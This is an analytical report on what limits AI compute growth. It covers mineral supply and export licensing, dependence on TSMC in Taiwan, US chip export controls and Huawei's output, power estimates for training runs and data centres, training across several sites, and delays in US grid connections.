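The claim that buyers couldn't replace the supply in time is weaker for gallium than for heavy rare earths. US companies held 3.4 tonnes of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks at their reported rate of use. They could easily hold more, since a full year's use would fit on one lorry and cost about $11 million. Recycling helps less than stockpiling would. One plant in New York recovers gallium from factory scrap, but nobody in the United States recovers it from old products, and rare earths are recycled only in small amounts.

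New refineries take years to build, but perhaps fewer than people assume. US output of rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025, though the country still used about 27,000. Processing of heavy rare earths is further behind. At least five US companies were building plants for this in 2025, but none yet had sustained commercial output. In August 2025 the US government lent $150 million for a separation plant at the Mountain Pass mine in California. Argus, a price-reporting firm, expects some projects involving Japan to ease the country's shortage in 2027 or 2028. Wu Chenhui, a Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times, doubts that progress will be smooth, because heavy rare earths are scarce and advanced uses require very high purity.

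Whether a shortage would affect AI depends on how suppliers ration. In 2026, helium was rationed by price, and chipmakers could afford it. Under export licensing, officials can refuse a buyer regardless of what it would pay. When gallium was refused in 2025, buyers got it through other countries at a higher price. The suspended October rule targeted that route, with a threshold of 0.1% of a product's value. An EUV machine costs about $270 million, so it would reach the threshold only with $270,000 worth of Chinese rare earths, which it may not contain. The magnets and motors inside the machine would easily reach the threshold if assessed separately.

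Enforcing that rule would be the most serious mineral threat to AI hardware over the next year or two, because it could delay chipmaking machines everywhere, not just in Japan. Enforcement would be difficult because China would have to track parts through thousands of foreign companies, and it would risk losing access to foreign equipment in retaliation. If the rule held, chip output would grow more slowly until new heavy rare earth refineries opened, around 2027–28 at the earliest under current plans.

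## Reliance on Taiwan, and the opposite shortages of the United States and China

The best chips come from fewer places than most of the materials that go into them. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and it makes nearly all of its newest generation, N2, in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies at the leading edge. AI depends on TSMC even more heavily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the company fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC also does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even the chips it makes in Arizona have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging before they can be used.

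### How a chain with spare capacity can fail

The binding-constraint formula uses the world supply of each input, wherever that supply is. To see what happens when one place stops, write $C_i$ for the world's capacity at stage $i$ and $s_i$ for the share of it in that place. What remains is

$$\text{output} = \min_i \, C_i\,(1 - s_i).$$

The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | World capacity | Share in one place | Left if that place stops |
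|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 110 | 80% | 22 |
| HBM | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Packaging | 130 | 98% | 2.6 |

In a normal year this industry makes 100 units, and packaging has the most spare capacity. If the shared location stops, output falls to 2.6 units, because almost all packaging is done there. Building more wafer fabs elsewhere would not raise output. Moving a tenth of the world's packaging elsewhere would raise it to 15.6.

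### What a stoppage in Taiwan would cost

Chips already in data centres would keep running, so a stoppage would first slow the growth of AI compute. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, though only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At those rates, a year without new chips would leave the world with 30–40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

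The output a fab loses to an earthquake or a power cut depends on how many half-made wafers are ruined. In the worst case, the fab has to scrap everything on its lines and loses about three months' output, even if it restarts the next day.

A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan's chipmakers got through the loss of Qatari helium in 2026 because ships and planes could bring helium from the United States instead. Under a blockade, the chipmakers would have to rely on their stocks, and finished chips could not leave. War damage would last longest, because new fabs take years to build and ASML already expects a shortage of EUV machines through 2028.

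### Arizona and the other alternatives

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and has since raised the planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion. President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at a ceremony there on 4 December 2026, and TSMC corrected it, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The tool dates in the table come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and the packaging date comes from *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026).

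| Arizona plant | Progress by December 2026 | Production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab, N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab, N3 | Structure finished in 2025, tools due from the last quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab, N2 and A16 | Under construction, tools due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | By 2029 |

Construction began on the fourth fab in March 2026 and on the fifth in December. A finished building can still be years from volume production, and at the second fab the gap will be about two years.

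Apple expects more than 100 million chips from TSMC's first Arizona fab in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported in July that the fab had also produced some of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, but that they were flown to Taiwan for packaging. Arizona's AI wafers give almost no protection against the loss of Taiwan until a plant with enough capacity to package them opens in the United States. Intel might provide that capacity sooner than TSMC, because Amazon and Google already plan to use its packaging.

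Once TSMC has finished all the fabs it has announced, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Most of the rest would presumably still be in Taiwan. TSMC's second Japanese fab is due to make N3 wafers in 2028. The company is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas. It has told officials there that a property tax cut would be the deciding factor, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

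Samsung and Intel could make chip designers less dependent on TSMC, but few designers want to go first. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that moving a design to another company's process takes years, the result may perform worse, and the wafer is a small part of a system's cost. Designers are also reluctant to pay for protection against a war that may never happen. Stratechery expects them to support a second foundry only when they see how much revenue they lose by waiting for TSMC's wafers. This seems right about their motives, though a foundry chosen for its spare capacity would protect them against a war just as well.

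### US export controls

The United States can buy the best chips but has trouble connecting enough power for them, while China adds power quickly but can't get enough advanced chips. The two countries make only a rough natural experiment, because the United States has also been short of chips, though much less so than China. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that cloud companies had begun arranging power five or six years earlier and now called TSMC's silicon the bottleneck. Customers who want more wafers have reason to tell their supplier this. But in December Wei joked on stage in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share, and AMD's Lisa Su used her turn to ask for some.

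China's shortage results largely from export controls set by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which first restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A year later it tightened the equipment rules and barred sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. In December 2024 it also restricted exports of HBM, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. By January 2026, however, Washington was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China.

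Announcing the HBM rule a month before enforcing it weakened the rule, because China could stockpile in the meantime. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that month. China's total stockpile was about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators.

Chinese companies also rented American AI chips that they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold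 is 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 1.7 kW each, they would draw only 1.3 MW.

Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts serving Chinese companies. Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommender systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

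The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and perhaps on the courts. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill that would let it regulate this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that the ban has applied since 2023. A data centre owner could cite the earlier advice to challenge the rule.

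Stratechery opposes the controls on chip sales because of the risk to Taiwan. It argues that if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China's best move would be to deprive it of TSMC, whose fabs Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. Stratechery would therefore let China buy Nvidia's chips and let Huawei buy from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks selling China advanced chips would be a big mistake for national security.

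The disagreement is over whether dependence on TSMC would restrain China more than the extra compute would strengthen it. China still had much to lose in 2025, because its phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi relied on TSMC for their processors. The controls have therefore removed only part of the restraint that Stratechery wants to keep, though for AI chips that part matters most.

### China's chips without EUV

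Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC is its main foundry. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints chips with repeated DUV exposures. According to Epoch AI, its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of TSMC's N3P. Huawei has made its dies smaller, probably to get more working ones. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, this would raise the share of dies without defects from 26% to 45%.

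A shortage of memory has limited Huawei's accelerator output more than a shortage of logic dies. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC could make the dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that China's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They expected Huawei to make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025 unless it found more foreign HBM. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography, which supports the view that memory is the tighter limit.

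Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, up from 800,000:

| Chip | Where its memory comes from | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

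The forecast for domestic HBM was nearly right, but Patel and colleagues misjudged how far other memory could replace it, since half of the year's chips do without HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this because the memory sits too far from the logic dies in a purported picture of the chip. Because its memory is slower, the 950PR is suited mainly to reading a user's request, which needs less memory traffic than writing the answer.

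Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Unlimited HBM would not have closed that gap. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100s, so even 5 million of them would have equalled 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

China's domestic HBM is improving slowly. CXMT's HBM3E yields are 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. If both companies' wafers hold similar numbers of dies, CXMT needs about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers for each working stack. The shortage is also raising prices. Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 20–50% in under two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to a Reuters report relayed in Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*.

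Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors, counting only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM:

| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Its lead in compute per gigabyte | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | About 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | About 100× |

More memory will therefore help Huawei less and less unless its chips also improve. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and still leave the company at about 11% of Nvidia's output.

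China has more compute than its own factories could have supplied. By Epoch AI's count, it held 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, about a fifth of the United States' share of roughly three-quarters. Huawei's output in 2026, however, is only one twenty-sixth of Nvidia's. Imported chips explain much of the difference between these two ratios. Because most of the compute in use in any year is new, China's share will fall if imports and rentals stop.

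The same imports make Chinese models a poor measure of Chinese hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia chips. Leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly for inference, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of the year's estimated output. They would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the size of the largest known site in August 2024.

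### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

On cost, it can't. A gigawatt of AI compute rents for $10–13 billion a year, by the figures in Patel's interview. Running it all year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed 8 cents each would cost

$$8.76 \times 10^{9}\ \text{kWh} \times \$0.08 \approx \$0.7\ \text{billion},$$

or 5–7% of the rent. Even free electricity would save no more than that. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, assuming that the Huawei chip costs $20,000. At the $37,000 reported in September, the gap is about six times. Huawei does better on memory speed per dollar, where the two chips tie at the lower price and the B300 leads by a factor of nearly two at the higher one.

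Extra power could make up for less efficient chips if a country had enough of them. Suppose Huawei's chips were as efficient as the H100, providing about 590,000 H100e per gigawatt, compared with about 850,000 for Blackwell servers. China would then need 1.4 GW to match each gigawatt of Blackwells. Matching Nvidia's 23 million H100e would take 39 GW instead of 27 GW, and China builds power stations fast, so it might find the extra 12 GW. But it would also need 26 times as many chips as Huawei is making in 2026. Huawei's 2026 chips need only about 1.5 GW, or 4.5 GW if they use three times as much energy as an H100 for the same work. The power ratio would be much worse against Rubin, since Nvidia claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

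China's lead in building power capacity could start to matter around 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e that year in an optimistic case, where Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. At the H100's efficiency, those chips would need 20–30 GW, about as much as Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

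## How much power training runs and data centres need

A training run needs power for its chips and for everything that keeps them working. Suppose a developer uses $N$ chips with a rated power of $w$ watts each, and the servers, network, cooling and electrical losses multiply that by a factor $k$. The run then needs

$$P = N \times w \times k.$$

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, makes a good worked example because Meta published how it trained the model. It dates from 2024 and is small by today's standards. Meta used 16,000 H100s at 700 W each, and Epoch AI took $k$ to be about 2.4, which gives the familiar 1.7 kW per chip:

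$$16{,}000 \times 1.7\ \text{kW} \approx 27\ \text{MW}.$$

Training lasted 72 days, so the energy used was at most

$$27.2\ \text{MW} \times 72 \times 24\ \text{h} \approx 47\ \text{GWh}.$$

This is an upper bound because 27 MW is the most the cluster could draw, with every chip and fan at full load. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit, estimates that AI servers draw around 70% of their rated power on average. At 70%, Llama would have used about 33 GWh. The white paper also gives the run's length as 90 days, which would raise the upper bound to 59 GWh.

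The amount of compute can't settle which length is right. Llama took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 16,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak would finish that in 29 days. They therefore averaged 40% of peak speed if training took 72 days, and 32% if it took 90. EPRI gives 30–40% as the usual range, so both fit. (Running at 40% of peak speed doesn't cut power to 40%, since a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal.)

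Much bigger runs soon followed. xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

### Where the power goes

Epoch AI broke down the factor $k$ for a data centre full of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks, running at its peak. Each layer of equipment multiplies the power of the layers inside it, so $k$ is 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44.

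| Part of the site | Multiplier | Watts per watt of GPU | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | – | 1.00 | 41% |
| Rest of the server: ordinary processors, links, storage | 1.53 | 0.53 | 22% |
| Switches between servers, management machines | 1.14 | 0.21 | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | 1.40 | 0.70 | 29% |

Other estimates of these shares are higher. GPUs can take 50–60% of the energy in hyperscale data centres (those of the biggest cloud companies), according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* Brookings estimates that whole servers take about 75% in large AI-optimised sites, compared with 63% in the table. Most of the gap comes from cooling. The last multiplier in the calculation, 1.4, is the site's PUE, but Google reports an average of 1.1 for its own data centres. Using 1.1 instead raises the GPUs' share to 52% and the servers' share to 80%.

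Better cooling can't save much more at the best sites. PUE can't fall below 1, so Google could cut its total by at most 9% this way. Changes to the equipment around the GPUs could save more, but EPRI calculates that removing all of the server overhead would save only as much as two to three years of normal progress in chips.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

A run's total compute is the number of chips times each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that peak it achieves ($u$), and the length of the run ($T$). Dividing by those quantities gives the power needed for a run of $C$ FLOP:

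$$P = \frac{C \times k}{e \times u \times T},$$

where $e$ is the chip's efficiency in FLOP per joule. Neither $k$ nor $u$ has shown a clear trend. Growth in power is therefore growth in compute divided by growth in efficiency and growth in length. With rounded historical figures, EPRI gets 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.3, so power has grown a little over twofold a year while compute grew fourfold.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that chip efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, doubling every two years. The H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt. The estimate rests on only nine widely used chips, and its confidence interval runs from 30% to 60%. A larger set of 47 GPUs sold between 2010 and 2023 improved by only 26% a year. Nvidia's B200, the first Blackwell chip to ship in quantity, arrived two years after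 the H100 and is about 60% more efficient, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU improved on the previous one by 67% in a little over a year. The leading chips may well be improving faster than the rest, but 40% looks like the optimistic end of the evidence.

Physical limits will not stop processors from becoming more energy efficient before 2030. A 2023 analysis estimated that today's kind of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Even if efficiency improved by 50% a year, reaching the lower figure would take about ten years.

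Lower-precision arithmetic can also reduce the power a training run needs. Training consists mostly of multiplying numbers, and shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less energy to move. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones at the same rated power, so switching to 8-bit could in theory halve a run's power. The real gain is probably smaller, since rounding errors can harm training. Developers can also make this switch only once, although even shorter formats may follow.

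Longer runs spread the same energy over more days. Run lengths grew by 26% a year among notable models since 2010, and by around 50% among the largest since 2018. Many now take about 100 days. They can't keep stretching, because a developer fixes much of its hardware and method at the start while both keep improving elsewhere. If they improve at a continuous rate $g$ a year, a run that starts at time $s$ and must end at time $t$ achieves an effective compute of

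$$e^{gs}\,(t - s),$$

which is greatest when the run lasts exactly $1/g$ years. An analysis from 2022 found a limit of 14–15 months, which corresponds to a 2.3-fold yearly improvement. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms alone improve training efficiency threefold a year. That would bring the limit down to 11 months, and better chips would shorten it further. Competition probably matters sooner than either limit, because the leading developers release new models every few months.

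### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

In August 2025 EPRI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4–16 GW. It started from a trend line through the biggest runs since 2012, which reached about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. The forecast assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year and that runs get 10–20% longer each year, which is slower than before. It also assumes that efficiency improves by 33% a year, the average of the two chip estimates, or by 52% if the move to 8-bit arithmetic doubles it once over the five years (1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.52). The table applies these rates over five years, and its middle row uses values halfway between the extremes.

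| Case | Efficiency | Run length | Power growth per year | Largest run, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large savings | 1.52× | 1.20× | 4.2 ÷ 1.82 = 2.3× | 5 GW |
| Middle | 1.42× | 1.15× | 4.2 ÷ 1.63 = 2.6× | 9 GW |
| Small savings | 1.33× | 1.10× | 4.2 ÷ 1.46 = 2.9× | 16 GW |

Compute growth adds as much uncertainty as the other two combined. The ends of its confidence interval, 3.6 and 4.9, give 4 GW and 19 GW in the middle case. EPRI drew all three rates at random many times and reported the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, 2.2× to 2.9× a year, which produces the 4–16 GW range.

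Epoch AI had reached a similar answer a year earlier by scaling up Llama's training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's, but chips four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic and a run three times as long would together cut the power needed 24-fold. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or 6 GW.

The weak point in both forecasts is that the growth rates depend on one another. If runs stop getting longer, a developer can buy more chips to keep compute growing fourfold, as EPRI assumed, or accept slower growth. More efficient chips might lead developers to train larger models on the same power. EPRI therefore also projected power directly from its past growth of 2.2× a year, which gives the bottom of its range. Records of large AI computing clusters show slower growth of 1.95× a year, which would take 80 MW to only about 2.3 GW by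 2030. If developers do not keep paying for fourfold growth, the 2030 figure will probably be nearer 2–4 GW than 9 GW.

### What has changed since the forecast

Sites have grown faster than the forecast required. EPRI's growth rates put the largest run at 0.4–0.6 GW by December 2026. In early November Epoch AI put the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW with cooling and losses. That is two to three times the forecast for the largest run. However, a site's total power can exceed that of any single run, because many sites run several jobs at once and an owner may rent out part of a site, as SpaceXAI has agreed to do for Anthropic at Colossus 2.

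Companies are also building sites large enough for the 1–2 GW training runs in EPRI's intermediate forecast for 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with an estimated 2,263 MW of IT power by mid-2028. Four others are due to pass 1.5 GW by then. At Epoch AI's default PUE for large cloud companies, Fairwater would need 2.7 GW in total. A 4 GW run would therefore require a site about 50% larger, or several sites working together. Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, so a company could still build a 4 GW site by 2030 if it started by about 2028, assuming construction takes two years.

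The one-off power saving from 8-bit arithmetic has largely happened. Epoch AI now describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major labs, whereas EPRI treated their adoption as likely but still to come. The switch makes the lower part of EPRI's range for 2030 more plausible, but it leaves less room for further savings. If chips became 33% more energy-efficient and runs 15% longer each year, and compute kept growing on trend, power for the largest run would now grow about 2.7-fold a year.

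It is hard to say whether compute has kept to its trend. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025, and most leading developers no longer disclose enough to estimate the power of a run. Anthropic's 2025 forecast that frontier runs would need 5 GW clusters by 2027 looks wrong, because outside analysts expect the company's entire capacity to be only 5–6 GW at the end of 2026.

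### Total AI power capacity

All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at once, according to Epoch AI, which is close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. The chips account for about 12 GW. Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip sold by its rated power, then multiplied by 2.5 to include everything else in the data centre.

Actual power use was lower. Only about four-fifths of that compute was probably in service yet, and it would have needed roughly 25 GW at full use. At 60–80% average use, it would have drawn perhaps 15–20 GW.

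Only rough figures are available for later dates. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, July 2026) gives "tens of gigawatts". The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and if efficiency improved 1.4-fold, power grew about 1.9-fold. At that rate the 30 GW would become about 56 GW by the end of 2026.

Several forecasts already look too low. In August 2025 EPRI assumed a total of 10 GW worldwide and expected more than 100 GW by 2030, half in the United States. It based its growth rates of 40–70% a year on chip production and company spending. Even at 70%, 10 GW would have grown to only 17 GW after a full year, but by December the chips sold needed nearly twice that. A small part of the difference arises because EPRI allowed 1.5 kW per H100, while Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 gives 1.75 kW. Most of it comes from a surge in chip sales during 2025. Ostrovsky now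 expects 100 GW in the United States alone by 2030 if trends continue, double EPRI's forecast.

The think tank RAND was closer. It forecast 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. At 1.9-fold yearly growth, the world would pass 68 GW in spring 2027 and 327 GW around the end of 2029. The 327 GW figure needs far more caution, because it would mean adding about 150 GW in 2029 alone, and Patel estimates that the world's EUV machines could print only 200 GW of chips in 2030.

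### How much of it goes to one run

Even a large developer uses a small part of this capacity, and a single training run uses a small part of the developer's share. OpenAI is the only leading developer to publish its total capacity over several years, and Epoch AI gives the figures as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasters expect each company to reach 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Together they would then have about a fifth of the world's capacity.

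Developers divide their compute between final training runs, experiments, and inference. In early disclosures, Google reported that inference used 60% of its machine learning energy, and Facebook reported that inference took 70% of its AI power capacity in 2022, though probably before it trained very large language models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that AI power was split about equally among the three uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research and training took more of OpenAI's compute than inference in 2024, and that the split was roughly even in 2025.

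Final training runs took less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to a chart in Ostrovsky. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

These shares allow a rough ceiling on OpenAI's largest run in 2025. Its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW over the year. Half of that went to research and training, and if a quarter of the half went to final runs, those runs averaged

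$$1.25\ \text{GW} \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \approx 160\ \text{MW}$$

across the year. Packing all of it into one 100-day run would have taken about 570 MW. EPRI's growth rates imply 180–230 MW for the largest run at the end of 2025, so OpenAI could have managed that comfortably while still serving its users and running its experiments.

In 2024 Epoch AI used a different method to estimate the power available to a single training run. It assumed that the US would have 30 GW of AI capacity in 2030, that the leading company would hold a third of it, and that the company could devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW. The first figure now looks too low and the second too high. If the US has 100 GW and the leading company holds 10%, roughly OpenAI's share of US capacity at the end of 2025, the estimate is still 8 GW.

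Training and inference differ in where they need power. Inference handles separate requests, so a company can spread it over many ordinary sites. The chips in a training run have to work together, and an 8 GW run would need more power than any US power plant can generate. The largest, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of about 7 GW.

### Training across several sites

During training, a model processes text in batches. For each batch, the chips calculate the gradient, which is how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors, and then update the weights. In data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites then add their gradients together and make the same update, so the copies stay identical.

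Data centres training one model together exchange data only once per batch, so the distance between them matters only if the exchange takes long compared with the computing. For very large models, each batch takes several seconds. Google has trained Gemini models in data centres in separate metropolitan areas. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the method on a model of 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

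Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a plan for a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia. Each site would be beside a gas power plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable would connect them. The sites would hold about 51,000 Blackwell racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of peak speed, they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4. More efficient chips would raise that total by 2030.

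The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments that the largest useful batch would be 1.1 billion tokens, far above the 63 million that DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion tokens | 1.8 million |
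| Time for each | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for the exchange | 5% of 4.8 seconds | About 240 ms |
| Signal travel time | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 ms |
| Gradient to send | 72 trillion numbers × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Sending time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits a second | About 190 ms |
| Total exchange | 24 + 190 | About 215 ms |

A petabit is a million gigabits, and 6 petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Most of the time allowed is spent transmitting the data at this bandwidth. Doubling the ring to 9,600 km would add only 24 ms, while halving the bandwidth would add 190 ms. The worst case adds five days to a 100-day run, though in practice the sites could start sending some of the gradient before they finish computing the rest.

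The plan depends heavily on batch size. With DeepSeek's batches of 63 million tokens, each batch would take under 0.3 seconds, and the exchange would nearly double the length of the run. More bandwidth would help only until the 24 ms of travel time became a large share of the exchange. Epoch AI's extrapolation is the least certain step in the argument. However, the imagined run is entirely pretraining, the initial learning from a huge body of text. Much of the compute in a real run now goes to generating data and practising tasks, which sites can do with far less communication.

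The network would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the data centres and racks. Supplying and burying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches about $120 million, compared with around $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks.

Finding the power could be harder than building the network. The 23 plants have 10.03 GW of spare capacity in total, and the run would need almost all of it. These plants often stand idle because grids reserve them for peak demand, when they could not supply both the grid and a data centre. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably wouldn't supply that much, and cites them only as a sign that enough power exists nearby. Operators would also need permits in many states, and any of the links could fail during training.

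Epoch AI expects developers to secure the biggest single sites they can and to link sites only when they run out of better options, probably for runs above 10 GW. A single campus is easier to run and would still suit any future training method that needs more communication. Companies have largely followed that order since. They are building single sites of 1–2 GW, and Microsoft is planning a network to train models across its regions.

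If developers do train models across linked sites, they will probably need fewer than the 23 in the plan. Four campuses the size of Fairwater would provide more than 10 GW, but the five largest planned campuses belong to different companies. Epoch AI has also studied training over the ordinary internet, in which volunteers or small firms pool their machines. The compute in these projects is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to reach the scale of the leading developers this decade.

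## Getting electricity to data centres

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, forecast that US data centres will need 21 GW more power in 2026 and another 84 GW in 2030 alone. A site can fail to get its share for four separate reasons, which news reports tend to lump together as a power shortage:

- **Too little generation:** the region's power plants can't cover peak demand and still leave a safe reserve.
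- **Too little transmission:** the power exists, but lines and substations can't carry it to the site. xAI's first data centre in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines.
- **Slow permission:** the grid might cope, but its operator hasn't finished checking.
- **Local refusal:** a council, a governor or a public vote stops the project.

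A data centre needs enough power generation, a substation with spare capacity and local planning approval, and having one does not make up for lacking another.

### How a large customer connects

The developer of a data centre applies to the local utility, giving a location and the most power the site will draw. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance, add the new load to a computer model of the grid when demand is highest. If a line or transformer overloads in the model, they work out what equipment would prevent it and quote a price. If the developer accepts, it gets a quote for the physical connection, signs an agreement and waits while the utility orders the equipment and builds. Power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue.

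Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) attributes much of the delay in connecting to the grid to first-come, first-served studies. Each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will be built and will pay for their upgrades. When one withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies of those behind it. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

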